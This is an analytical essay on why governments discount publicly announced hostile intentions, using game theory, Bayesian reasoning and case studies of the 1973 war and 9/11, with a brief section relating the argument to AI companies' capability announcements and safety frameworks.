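# Why institutions discount openly announced intentions, and what this predicts for AI warnings

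## Strategic surprise, warning and announced intentions

A strategic surprise is an event that overturns a government's or organisation's assumptions and catches it unprepared, whether or not there were signs beforehand. The standard examples are Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973, and al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington on 11 September 2001. Scholars and former intelligence officers have studied such cases for more than sixty years, mostly to find out why the victims did not anticipate the attacks.

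Before several surprise attacks, the attacker had said in public what it wanted to do. Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, issued a declaration of war on the United States in 1996 and a call to kill Americans in 1998. According to StrategyPage's *Pearl Harbor and 9-11*, American leaders "preferred to treat the threat as criminal rather than military". Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, talked openly of a coming battle with Israel for more than two years before he started one. These are examples of announced intentions, which are an actor's public statements of what it plans to do or build. They ought to make surprise harder, because governments can read them without needing spies to uncover the plan. Yet the governments concerned had access to the announcements and were still unprepared.

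Many surprises do not fit this pattern. Japan kept the Pearl Harbor plan secret, and before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia made its preparations look like training exercises. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, call deception the easiest way to achieve surprise. Even an actor who is open about the aim usually hides the operation, as bin Laden did when he announced a war but kept the plan to use aeroplanes secret.

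### What makes a surprise strategic

Some writers reserve the term "strategic surprise" for unexpected military attacks. *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* argues against this because the effect on the victim matters more than the perpetrator's intent. Iran's revolutionaries, for example, wanted to depose the Shah, and surprised Washington only as a by-product. Langan Riekhof and Lin also focus on effects, calling a surprise strategic if it surprises someone responsible for the relevant policy, deeply disrupts at least one domain, and requires a major response. They admit that the last condition makes the label partly a matter of choice, since policymakers decide what to respond to.

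The Israeli scholar Ariel Levite defines surprise more compactly, as the sudden realisation that one has been working from a wrong picture of the threat. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) singles this out as one of the simplest and most powerful definitions. Surprise in this sense depends on what the victim believes, so a public announcement does not rule it out. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, for example, Americans were surprised because they had thought the country too backward to get there first, not because they had thought a satellite impossible.

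### Warning, strategic and tactical

A warning is meant to make a decision-maker act before harm occurs. An announced intention usually has another purpose, such as gaining recruits, prestige or a concession, and its author seldom wants the target to prepare. Someone on the target's side has to turn the announcement into a warning and then persuade a busy decision-maker to accept it. Henry Kissinger, as US national security adviser, reputedly told intelligence officers that they had warned him but not convinced him.

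Strategic warning is notice that a threat exists and is growing, without a date, place or method, while tactical warning specifies when, where or how a particular event will happen. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, distinguishes them in roughly this way, but usage varies a lot. Cynthia Grabo, an American analyst who wrote the main Cold War handbook on the subject, reserved "strategic warning" for the judgement that an enemy has probably decided to use force. Proctor found so many rival definitions among American intelligence agencies that he wants the agencies to drop both terms. The broad distinction is still useful because an announced intention provides strategic warning at best, and the officials who receive it tend to wait for tactical warning.

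Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war to argue that it can be a mistake for military planners to count on an unambiguous warning, which may never come. The months before September 2001 look similar. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, thirty-three communications intercepted that summer indicated a "possible, imminent terrorist attack". Seet, in *Did the Terrorist Attacks of 11 September 2001 Confirm the Thesis...*, an article on whether such failures can be avoided, concludes that American intelligence gave political and strategic warning and missed only the particulars of the plot. He blames the policy response as much as the missing tactical warning.

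A warning without a date is hard to act on, because troops cannot stay on alert for years. How far this excuses officials depends on the remedy. The management scholar Max Bazerman and his co-author Michael Watkins use the term "predictable surprise" for an event that catches an organisation off guard although its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it. *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (Bazerman 2006) lists what the US government knew about the threat to aircraft before the 2001 attacks: hijackers had tried in 1994 to turn an Air France jet into a missile aimed at the Eiffel Tower, a failed plot that came to light in 1995 involved seizing eleven American airliners, and official reports had described lax screening at US airports. Nobody knew which flights or buildings would be attacked, but better screening would have helped in any case, so the strategic warning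 was enough to act on. In 1973, by contrast, the date mattered a great deal, because Israel's main remedy was to call up its reserves, which it could not do indefinitely.

### Signals and noise

The usual terms for what a victim could have known come from Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) reconstructed the intelligence as it had looked to the participants before the attack. She called the pieces of information that point to the coming event "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them "noise".

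Washington had plenty of signals before the attack on Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. It lacked the date, the list of targets and a correct estimate of how desperate and daring Japan's leaders were. The signals were scattered among several agencies. Some were lost among signs that Japan would advance south or into Siberia, bureaucracy delayed others, and secrecy rules kept others from people who could have used them. Some of the competing signs were also accurate, since Japan advanced south at the same time as it attacked Hawaii.

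The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the book's foreword, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces in part. Schelling called Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary blunder" by a remarkably well-informed government. He worried less about a lack of skill in reading signals than about "a poverty of expectations", a habit of watching for a few familiar dangers.

An announced intention is easy to notice, and secrecy rules don't restrict it. But each time an actor threatens war and no war follows, the next threat becomes easier to dismiss as noise, even if the actor means it more seriously than before.

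### Capability and intention

Intelligence analysts commonly treat a threat as capability (what an actor can do) plus intention (what it has decided to do). An announcement is evidence about intention, but it does not show that the actor has the means, and the actor may change its mind. A 1992 task force for the Director of Central Intelligence, which Proctor cites, noted that foreign leaders' intentions are often unsettled early in a crisis, so analysts are trying to predict decisions that nobody has made yet.

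Grabo thought that warning had failed more often for lack of political perception than for lack of military evidence, though she added that nearly all Western nations had at some time badly misjudged other powers' capabilities too. Michael Handel, a scholar of military surprise, concluded that it is always safer to plan around what an enemy can do. The advice is sound, but many states could do a lot of damage, and a government that prepared against all of them would run out of money. In practice, governments go back to guessing at intentions.

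Analysts can also overestimate a threat. In 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before, practised deception and obstructed inspectors, so disbelieving his denials seemed prudent. After the invasion American forces found no such programme, so a rule of always assuming the worst would have failed in this case.

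### Four ways to fail

"They ignored the announcement" can mean four different things.

Governments have limited attention, so they may miss even a publicly announced intention. Although a National Intelligence Estimate of July 1995 predicted terrorist attacks in the United States, the official commission on the September 11 attacks concluded that al-Qaeda was not conspicuous in American intelligence until around 1999, eleven years after its founding, according to the History News Network.

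Institutions may hear an announced intention but not believe it, taking it for bluff, bargaining or talk for a home audience. Israel in 1973 is a close example. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, writes that Israeli intelligence had ample evidence that Egypt and Syria intended to attack, but subordinated it to the preconception that Arab states would not start a war they could not hope to win.

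Institutions that discounted an announced aim may have believed in it but doubted its timing or feasibility. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts detected a Communist build-up but did not expect a major attack during the Tet holiday. Israeli officers had Hamas's invasion plan more than a year before 7 October 2023, and The New York Times reported that they thought the group could not carry it out. Neither case involved a public announcement, but institutions can doubt the timing or feasibility of an announced aim in the same way.

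Institutions may also believe a warning and not act on it. Schelling counted this as *surprise*, though that seems the wrong word. He included procrastination, decisions delayed by internal disagreement, and the inability of people to rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion. *The Trump Administration and the COVID-19 crisis* (2022) describes a slow federal response "despite ample warning".

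The remedy depends on why a government fails to act on an announced intention. Wider monitoring helps only if the government has not heard the announcement. Evidence of sincerity may persuade a government that has heard it but doesn't believe it, though this evidence doesn't show when the action will come. Neither remedy moves a leader who is already convinced but finds the precautions too burdensome. Ikani makes a related distinction by grading warnings separately on analysis, communication and the receptivity of decision-makers.

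Telling the four apart afterwards is harder than defining them. A leader who did not want to pay for precautions has a reason to say later that the threat had not seemed credible, and may not be lying. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman described busy people who half-notice something troubling, suspect that knowing more would not make them happier, and look no further. Asked whether such people failed to notice or noticed and failed to act, he said the answer was "often somewhere in the middle". A single disaster can also involve several failures in different offices.

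### Cognitive, organisational and political causes

Explanations of these failures fall into three groups: cognitive (how individuals interpret evidence), organisational (how information travels) and political (the drawbacks of acting). Bazerman uses these headings. Parker and Stern (2002), in *Blindsided?*, apply nearly the same ones to September 11, and *The Trump Administration and the COVID-19 crisis* applies them to the pandemic, so they are useful beyond military attacks. But because all three works study failures, they can't show that the wishful thinking or blocked communication they identify was absent when governments succeeded.

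Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor*, an article from the CIA's archive, points to national stereotypes and wishful thinking as cognitive causes. Bazerman adds a bias towards inaction. In an experiment by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, participants considered a disease that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill a smaller number through side effects. Many participants would not accept even one death from the vaccine. Leaders face a similar choice. If they mobilise against a threat that never arrives, they have caused the resulting harm themselves, while the harm from waiting looks like somebody else's doing.

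The organisational causes are easier to document. Before September 11, legal and cultural barriers slowed the sharing of information between foreign intelligence agencies and domestic police. Scattered files and secrecy rules caused similar problems in 1941.

Political causes often work through the cognitive ones. Bazerman estimated that complying with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would cost the United States $50–100 billion a year, and observed that the groups with most to lose from strong measures were the quickest to believe that the problem was small. The distinction between misreading the evidence and objecting to the cost is therefore somewhat artificial for such people.

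### Three schools of explanation

Bazerman also warns that people tend to settle on one cause and leave the others unaddressed. This is partly true of the literature on intelligence failure, which Erik Dahl, a former US Navy intelligence officer, sorts into three schools.

The traditional school holds that intelligence failure is inevitable because of ordinary human psychology and because policymakers often refuse to believe a good warning. Richard Betts made the best-known case for this view. Reformists blame rigid barriers between and within agencies, and are more hopeful because governments can redesign agencies. The contrarian school says the information was missing. Levite argues that accurate signals may never have existed, and that in hindsight people treat anything resembling the later event as a signal. Dahl rejects the common belief that analysis alone can prevent surprise attacks,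 according to *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, a review of his 2013 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

Public announcements seem to count against the contrarians, since anyone could read at least the aim. They can reply that the date, place and method were still missing. A better reply is that hindsight may create the puzzle. Historians remember the threats that came true, but leaders also hear many that come to nothing, and a leader who discounts them all will be right most of the time. A list of announced attacks therefore cannot show on its own that discounting is an error. Showing that would also require knowing how often similar announcements went unfulfilled and how burdensome it would have been to take them all seriously.

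### The counterparts in AI

Both announced intentions and warning signs have counterparts in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models announce capability goals. In its 2018 charter, for instance, OpenAI says it will try to build systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The counterparts to warning signs are early warning indicators, which are measurements or events agreed or understood to show that a danger is approaching, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability. Several companies include such indicators in a safety framework, a published document that names dangerous capability levels and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Intelligence services have long kept lists of indicators for enemy attack, and by the criteria Proctor collects, a good indicator is timely,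 observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. The older idea of a threat as capability plus hostile intention fits AI less well, because an AI company announces a capability it does not yet have and intends no harm by it. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that technological disruption can happen without anyone intending it.

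## The theory of when an announcement deserves belief

A government that hears a rival announce a plan has to judge how likely the rival is to carry it out, then decide what to do given that likelihood. Game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose while anticipating each other's choices, helps a lot with the judgement, while the decision needs only a simple rule about what the government stands to lose. Keeping the two separate matters because a government can judge the likelihood well and still decide badly.

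### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not they are sincere. It can still be believable. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company called Rayco that wants to put a new employee, Sally, in a demanding job if her ability is high and an easy job if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability. If the wrong job would make her miserable, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, Sally will want that job and claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

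Many threats resemble Sally's claim to the better-paid job. A state seeking a concession wants its opponent to expect a war, whether or not it would fight one. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) summarises the usual conclusion in international relations theory that observers should ignore an action if the actor loses nothing by taking it, because actors with benign and malign intentions could equally well take it.

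When the interests of speaker and listener only partly conflict, talk can still carry some information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and she would like Rayco to overestimate it by 10 points. If Rayco took exact figures at face value, she would add 10. Rayco would learn to subtract 10, she would then add 20, and soon the figures would carry no information.

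She can still say "low" or "high", however. Suppose Rayco takes "low" to mean below 30 and "high" to mean above 30, and estimates her ability at the midpoint of the range, 15 or 65. If her ability is 25, she wants Rayco to think it is 35. An estimate of 15 is 20 points too low for her and an estimate of 65 is 30 points too high, so, if she minds errors in both directions equally, she truthfully says "low". Saying "high" would exaggerate her ability more than she wants. If she wanted Rayco to overestimate her by 25 points or more, Rayco could learn nothing even from these two words. In general, the closer the interests of speaker and listener, the more the listener can learn. A rival's vague statement that a province matters a great deal may therefore deserve some belief even when its precise account of what it would sacrifice for the province does not.

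*Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, shows that no cheap talk is informative when one side's gain is always the other's loss. But according to the notes, the two sides' interests align to some degree more often than one might think. Even enemies usually both want to avoid a war neither intended.

Ignoring words can also become self-sustaining. If Rayco never listens, Sally may as well talk nonsense, which gives Rayco good reason not to listen. Neither can gain by changing behaviour alone, and game theorists call this situation a babbling equilibrium. Every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie, since real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Still, a foreign ministry that dismisses all of a hostile leader's speeches as propaganda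 is in much the same position, and would not notice if the speeches became sincere.

Statements about plans raise a further problem, because the listener's reaction can change the speaker's plan. Farrell and Rabin call a statement "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and "self-committing" if being believed gives the speaker a reason to follow through. If Susan hopes to eat with a friend and tells him which restaurant she is going to, her statement is both. A threat meant to extract a concession is not self-signaling, because a bluffer also wants the target to believe it. An announced attack is usually not self-committing, because a target that believes it will prepare, which makes the attack less attractive. On this theory, Israeli officials had reasonable grounds to discount Sadat's talk of battle before 1973, because Egypt stood to gain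 from Israeli fear whether or not it meant to fight.

### Costly signals

The standard solution is a costly signal, an action or commitment that an insincere actor would lose too much by imitating. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for leaders to send one. They can sink costs, which means bearing them up front, for example by mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, typically because voters or colleagues would punish them for backing down.

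Suppose a concession is worth 9 units to a leader who cares enough to fight for it and 5 to one who doesn't, and mobilising uses up 7 units. Only the leader who would fight gains by mobilising, so the opponent can infer resolve from the mobilisation. A leader can also signal resolve by tying hands, for example with a public vow to defend a city. The vow does the leader no harm if the enemy backs off, but a leader who vows and then abandons the city may lose office. Leaders who wouldn't fight are deterred from making the vow because the enemy might not back off.

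In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war, since leaders who have made backing down painful are more likely to fight if the opponent does not yield. Fearon acknowledges the puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not apply to all real cases.

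Part of the answer may be that real signals are mixtures. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds of cost to Fearon's pair. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, and reducible costs are costs that the signaller has already paid but can recover by carrying out the threat. An American nuclear base in an allied country involves both sunk and installment costs. Quek puts the specialised infrastructure for holding the weapons at existing airbases at $384 million in total, and the upkeep of a single base at roughly $260 million a year. An ally judging American resolve therefore has to ask whether Washington will keep paying, as well as what it has already spent. (Quek also tested the four kinds experimentally.)

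Mobilisation is an even more complicated case, because troops at the border improve the odds of winning. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* includes this effect in its model and finds that bluffing becomes possible again, so an opponent who sees the troops still cannot be sure that the state would use them.

A larger difficulty is that sincere actors may not send costly signals either. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying one's hands to the oaths and hostages that ancient Greek city-states exchanged. Schelling developed it in the 1950s and 1960s to explain how the United States could credibly threaten a nuclear war that would also destroy the United States. Reiter argues from the Cold War record that states mostly avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. An actor planning a surprise attack has another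 reason to avoid conspicuous preparations. If Reiter is right, an observer who believes announcements only after seeing a costly signal will disbelieve many sincere actors.

### Statements that hurt the speaker

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) argues that some statements are informative even though they are easy to make, because the reaction to them is likely to hurt the speaker. A state that reveals hostile aims to another can expect it to arm, look for new allies or even attack first. A state without such aims has little reason to invite that, so the likely reaction deters many speakers who don't mean what they say.

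Trager's example is a position that Germany conveyed privately through diplomatic channels. Germany had not staked its reputation before a domestic audience or spent anything on the message, and the wording was so non-committal that nobody could have held Germany to it. Neither of Fearon's mechanisms applied, so if such a message carries information, something else must explain it.

The exception depends on the statement's net effect on the speaker, because a statement that provokes one audience may please another. Bin Laden's declaration of war invited American retaliation, but it also appealed to recruits, and an AI company that warns about its own product may be impressing investors. The exception also requires the speaker to expect a reaction from the target. If a government is known to dismiss hostile statements, making one carries little risk. More people will then make them for effect,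 and the statements will become as uninformative as the government had assumed.

### How far an announcement should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns all this into numbers. Imagine 1,000 actors who could attack, of whom 5%, or 50, intend to. Suppose 80% of those who intend to attack announce it, which makes 40 sincere announcements. If 40% of the other 950 also announce an attack, for effect or for bargaining, that adds 380 empty ones. An observer who hears an announcement is then hearing one of 420, of which 40 are sincere:

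40 ÷ (40 + 380) = 9.5%

The announcement has roughly doubled the probability of an attack, but an attack remains unlikely. Now suppose that announcing is more damaging to actors who don't mean it, so only 5% of them announce. Empty announcements fall to 47.5 on average, while sincere actors still make 40. An announcement now raises the probability of an attack to 40 ÷ 87.5, or about 46%.

An announcement changes the observer's estimate according to how much more often it is made by actors who will follow through than by actors who will not. If the rates are 80% and 40%, the ratio is 2, and if they are 80% and 5%, it is 16. If both groups announced at the same rate, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 5%, which is the babbling case. In practice, then, the observer mainly needs to know how often actors who will not follow through say the same thing.

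Speakers can fail to follow through without having lied, because some change their minds and others overestimate what they can do. Such speakers are common in science and technology. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that many discoveries advertised as revolutionary do not survive independent testing, and cite cold fusion, which would have transformed energy production had it held up. A listener who was certain that the cold-fusion researchers were sincere could still have been right to doubt their claim.

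By the same arithmetic, an observer learns little when no costly signal appears. Suppose that only 20% of real attackers send a costly signal, as Reiter's argument suggests might happen, and that 1% of the others do. Seeing the signal raises the probability of attack from 5% to 51%. Not seeing it lowers the probability only to about 4%, because 80% of attackers never send it. An official who says "they would have mobilised by now if they were serious" is assuming that much more than 20% of attackers send the signal.

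### When to act

A 9.5% chance of attack can justify a precaution if the loss it would prevent is large enough relative to its cost. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L that has probability p, a government should take it when p is greater than C/L. If the loss is 12 times the cost, the threshold is one twelfth, or 8.3%, so a 9.5% chance is high enough to act on.

The weak announcement raises the probability of an attack from 5%, which is below that threshold, to 9.5%, which is above it. An official who hears it is right to conclude that there will probably be no attack, since the odds against one are more than nine to one, but doing nothing would be a mistake. Disbelief and inaction are separate errors, and a government can make either without the other. If the loss were only twice the cost of the precaution, the threshold would be 50%, and a government would be right not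 to act even if it took the stronger announcement seriously and put the probability of an attack at 46%.

A story in the notes to Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) shows how misleading a good forecasting record can be. A British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 reputedly said that worriers had predicted war to him year after year, that he had denied it each time, and that he had been wrong only twice. That is an excellent forecasting record, but the two years he got wrong were presumably 1914 and 1939, when the world wars began.

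The 8.3% threshold applies only if the precaution works fully. If it would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 16.7%, and the weak announcement no longer justifies acting, although the strong one still does. With a probability of 9.5% and a loss 12 times the cost, the precaution has to prevent at least seven eighths of the loss to be worthwhile, and few defences against a surprise attack would do that. The rule also treats the chance of attack as fixed, so it undervalues a precaution that deters the attacker and overvalues one that provokes an attack. Waiting can be sensible too, if better information will arrive in time to use it.

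A government can often take a smaller precaution. Moving supplies or updating plans might cost a tenth as much as a full mobilisation and prevent a third of the loss. The threshold for taking this precaution would be 2.5%, so the government should have taken it before the announcement.

Policymakers who act on a warning take personal risks that the country doesn't share. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* notes that a policymaker who acts on a warning that turns out to be wrong visibly loses political capital, damages relationships, and may get a reputation for crying wolf. If this doubles the cost of acting as the policymaker sees it, their personal threshold rises to 16.7%, the same as when the precaution is only half effective. Such a policymaker may fully understand the danger and still not act on a 9.5% chance of attack, and better intelligence will not help if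 the probability stays at 9.5%.

### False alarms and the warning paradox

A government that acts on low-probability threats will usually act unnecessarily. In the example with 420 announcements, a government that took precautions after every one would spend 420 units to prevent 40 losses of 12 units each, or 480 units in total. It would come out only 60 units ahead, and because 380 of the announcements would be false alarms, it would appear wrong to observers about nine times out of ten.

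Some of the distrust that follows empty threats is justified. If an actor makes threat after threat and does nothing, observers should conclude that its empty announcements are common. If they raise their estimate of that rate from 5% to 40%, for example, their confidence that the next threat is real should fall from 46% to 9.5%. In this example, a 9.5% chance is still enough to act on, but people who have learned to disbelieve a speaker tend to stop taking precautions as well. An enemy can exploit this habit by mobilising and standing down repeatedly until the target no longer responds.

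The warning paradox makes it even harder to learn from experience. When a correct warning leads to precautions, the attacker loses the advantage of surprise and calls off the attack, so the warning looks like a false alarm. Betts takes the point from the historian Avi Shlaim, who observed that an intelligence service would succeed by making its own prediction false.

When no attack follows a warning, how much that should count against the person who gave it depends on whether precautions deter attacks. Suppose a commander thinks an analyst is equally likely to be good or useless. An attack is really coming 50% of the time when a good analyst raises the alarm, and 5% of the time when a useless one does. The analyst raises the alarm, the commander calls up the reserves, and no attack comes. If a call-up never deters an attacker, this outcome is nearly twice as likely with a useless analyst,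 and the commander's confidence that the analyst is good should drop from 50% to about 34%. If a call-up always deters an attacker, no attack would have come in either case, and the commander has learned nothing about the analyst. Real commanders rarely know which situation they are in, because the enemy doesn't explain why it didn't attack.

Israel had such an episode five months before the October 1973 war. According to Betts's notes, the Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May than in October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with the intelligence officers whose reassurances he had challenged. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them, and in October, when he was right, he could not influence his colleagues. His standing would have suffered in the same way whether Egypt had called off an attack in May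 or never planned one then.

### Betts's argument that failure is inevitable

Betts, an American political scientist, generalised these difficulties into an argument that reorganising the agencies cannot prevent strategic intelligence failures. He wrote that in the major cases the information had usually been there, and leaders had often heard correct estimates and dismissed them. Trujillo (2012), in *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?*, applies the theory to the September 11 attacks and describes the three obstacles that Betts thought no reform could remove. Evidence is ambiguous, so people fall back on intuition. Analysts respond to the ambiguity by hedging, which lets leaders pick whatever suits their policy. Reforms decay because they are expensive and bring few visible benefits between crises.

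The familiar remedies have problems too. Worst-case analysis, which treats every threat as real, is costly and weakens the response to the threats that matter. Multiple advocacy, which gives leaders several competing assessments, makes it easier for them to choose the most convenient one. A devil's advocate, someone appointed to argue against the prevailing view, is easy to dismiss because they would object regardless of the evidence, which the theory of cheap talk calls babbling. Merging agencies removes some rivalries, but they tend to come back. Teaching leaders to notice their own biases would address the problem more directly, but they have no time for it. Betts writes that even as a low-level National Security Council staffer, he never managed to read all the intelligence relevant to his work.

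Two details in Betts's notes support this pessimism. First, American officials contributed to the failure over the Cyprus crisis of 1974 by concentrating on the latest raw reports and neglecting finished analysis, whereas the failure in October 1973 came largely from trusting finished analysis over raw warning signs. A rule that corrected one of these mistakes would have encouraged the other. Second, Israelis proposed reforms after 1973, such as a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central evaluation unit. Betts matches each to something the United States had already created, and American intelligence had also failed to foresee the October war.

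The claim that failures are inevitable is almost certainly true if it means that some will always happen. In the Bayes example, 10 of the 50 attackers announce nothing, so a government that responds perfectly to announcements will still miss them. Betts kept to this modest version in a later book. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print Enemies of Intelligence* (2007), he wrote there that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures" and recommended incremental reform. But it doesn't follow that any particular failure was unavoidable, or that failures can't become much rarer.

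The claim that surprise happens mainly because leaders disbelieve warnings is hard to test. Betts's *Surprise Attack* (1982) defends it with cases from Pearl Harbor to the Arab-Israeli wars, and Copple cites research finding that American intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Tet Offensive, the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which leaders pursuing other policies did not recognise. All of these are cases of surprise, so they cannot show how often leaders dismiss good warnings. Ikani adds that scholars usually sort warnings into successes and failures, and so overlook those that left a government better prepared but did not avert the crisis. Counting these would probably make the record look better.

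Trujillo's test case also fits the theory less well than the essay suggests. Presidents Clinton and Bush and their senior advisers understood that bin Laden was a serious threat, and the president's daily brief of 6 August 2001 described likely targets and methods, but Bush's cabinet did not meet to consider a new policy on al-Qaeda until 4 September. Trujillo attributes the inaction to the leaders' preconceptions. But people who understand a threat and do little about it may think the available responses have too many drawbacks. Clinton faced impeachment proceedings and remembered the disastrous intervention in Somalia, and chose options with little domestic risk, such as covert action. Trujillo also notes that the government successfully raised its defences before the millennium celebrations, which is hard to explain if leaders were always unable to act on warnings.

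Every remedy on Betts's 1978 list is meant to improve what analysts report or what leaders believe. If the obstacle was the cost of precautions, the list is missing ways to make them cheaper, which would justify acting on weaker warnings.

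## Case studies of attacks that were announced or rehearsed openly

Egypt, al-Qaeda and Hamas all made their hostile aims public before their surprise attacks. In each case, someone on the other side noticed and raised the alarm. Some warnings got no further than a junior officer's superior, while others reached the US president.

### Egypt and Syria, 1973

Sadat announced that 1971 would be the "year of decision" in Egypt's conflict with Israel, which had occupied the Sinai Peninsula since 1967. The year ended without a war, and in January 1972 he blamed the delay on the fighting between India and Pakistan, which had distracted his Soviet suppliers. In April 1973 he told Newsweek that Egypt was mobilising in earnest for a battle that had become inevitable. By then even Egyptians were joking about his deadlines. His army also rehearsed in plain view of the Israelis across the Suez Canal,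 and it called up and released reservists about twenty times in 1973.

Israel's Military Intelligence, the army branch that produced the country's national estimates, discounted all this because of a theory that Israelis came to call "the concept". *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) summarises the theory as the belief that Egypt would not try to retake Sinai until it had enough air power to support a ground offensive, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The theory was originally based on good intelligence from a source close to Sadat, who had supplied evidence that Egypt regarded long-range aircraft or missiles as a condition for war. But in October 1972 Sadat told his commanders to prepare a limited attack with the weapons they had. Military Intelligence kept the theory and explained each new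 sign of preparation as an exercise.

The theory also involved mirror imaging, assuming that another actor weighs costs and benefits as one would. Israeli analysts asked whether Egypt could win. According to Hanauer and Connell, Sadat wanted to force Israel to negotiate over Sinai by trapping it in a war of attrition it could not sustain, which did not require an Egyptian victory.

The chief of staff lost credibility after the false alarm in May 1973, while Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, gained it because he had called war unlikely and none came. It is still unclear whether Zeira had read Egypt's intentions correctly. Sadat wrote in his memoirs that he had never meant to attack in May and had staged the preparations to deceive Israel. But he had an interest in appearing cunning, and other accounts say he postponed a real attack.

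A few days before the war, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer, wrote two reports arguing that the Egyptian exercise along the canal was a cover for an all-out assault. His superior did not pass them on to headquarters. *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) mentions him as a forerunner of the junior soldiers who warned about Hamas fifty years later. On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan told Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, in person that Syrian forces were in position for war. But Meir relied on Military Intelligence to interpret such warnings, and on 5 October Zeira still rated the probability of war as low.

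The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, received a definite warning the night before the attack. The chief of staff then asked for a full mobilisation and a pre-emptive air strike. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, wanted a smaller call-up, and Meir refused the strike because she feared losing American support if Israel fired first. By then the leaders believed the warning but still hesitated for political reasons.

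The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, mainly blamed the concept, a cognitive cause. Bruce Riedel, a former American intelligence analyst quoted by Hanauer and Connell, says Israel's political leaders believed in it as deeply as the analysts did. The main organisational cause was that one agency did the estimating for everyone. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American research institute, Israel responded by giving the Mossad and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, their own analysts. It also created an office inside Military Intelligence to argue against the prevailing view.

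### Al-Qaeda, 1996–2001

An Arabic newspaper in London published bin Laden's declaration of August 1996, which he directed mainly at American troops in Saudi Arabia. In February 1998, he and four other militants issued a statement calling it a duty for Muslims in any country to kill Americans, including civilians. He repeated this call to the American broadcaster ABC that May. In August, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people, and in October 2000 it killed seventeen sailors aboard the destroyer USS Cole. After these attacks, it was unreasonable to dismiss the declarations as empty threats.

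The CIA set up a unit to track bin Laden in January 1996, before he declared war on the United States. In December 1998 the agency's director, George Tenet, wrote to colleagues that they were at war with bin Laden and should spare no people or money. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that this memorandum had little effect on the other intelligence agencies. It also found that the agencies wrote no new National Intelligence Estimate on terrorism between 1997 and the attacks, so the government never had a full joint assessment of what al-Qaeda had become.

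No single office stopped the warning, which also reached presidents and their advisers. The commission sorted the failures into imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It considered imagination the most important because it did not believe that leaders had understood the gravity of the threat. This seems to conflict with the evidence that Clinton, Bush and their senior advisers took bin Laden seriously, but al-Qaeda had killed fewer than fifty Americans before September 2001, and an official could sincerely call it a serious threat while picturing another embassy bombing. Bin Laden's declarations did not indicate the scale of what he was planning.

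The political scientist Amy Zegart puts more weight on organisation. In *Spying Blind* (2007) she argues that the CIA and the FBI, which had developed for other purposes, failed to adapt to terrorism in the 1990s even though their leaders knew they had to. Between 1991 and 2001 a dozen studies made 340 recommendations for improving American intelligence, and Zegart found that officials took no action on 268 of them. She also counts 23 occasions on which the two agencies missed a chance to disrupt the September 11 plot. In January 2000, for example, CIA officers learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had an American visa. The agency did not get him onto a watchlist until late August 2001, when he was already in the United States. He became one of the hijackers of the plane that hit the Pentagon.

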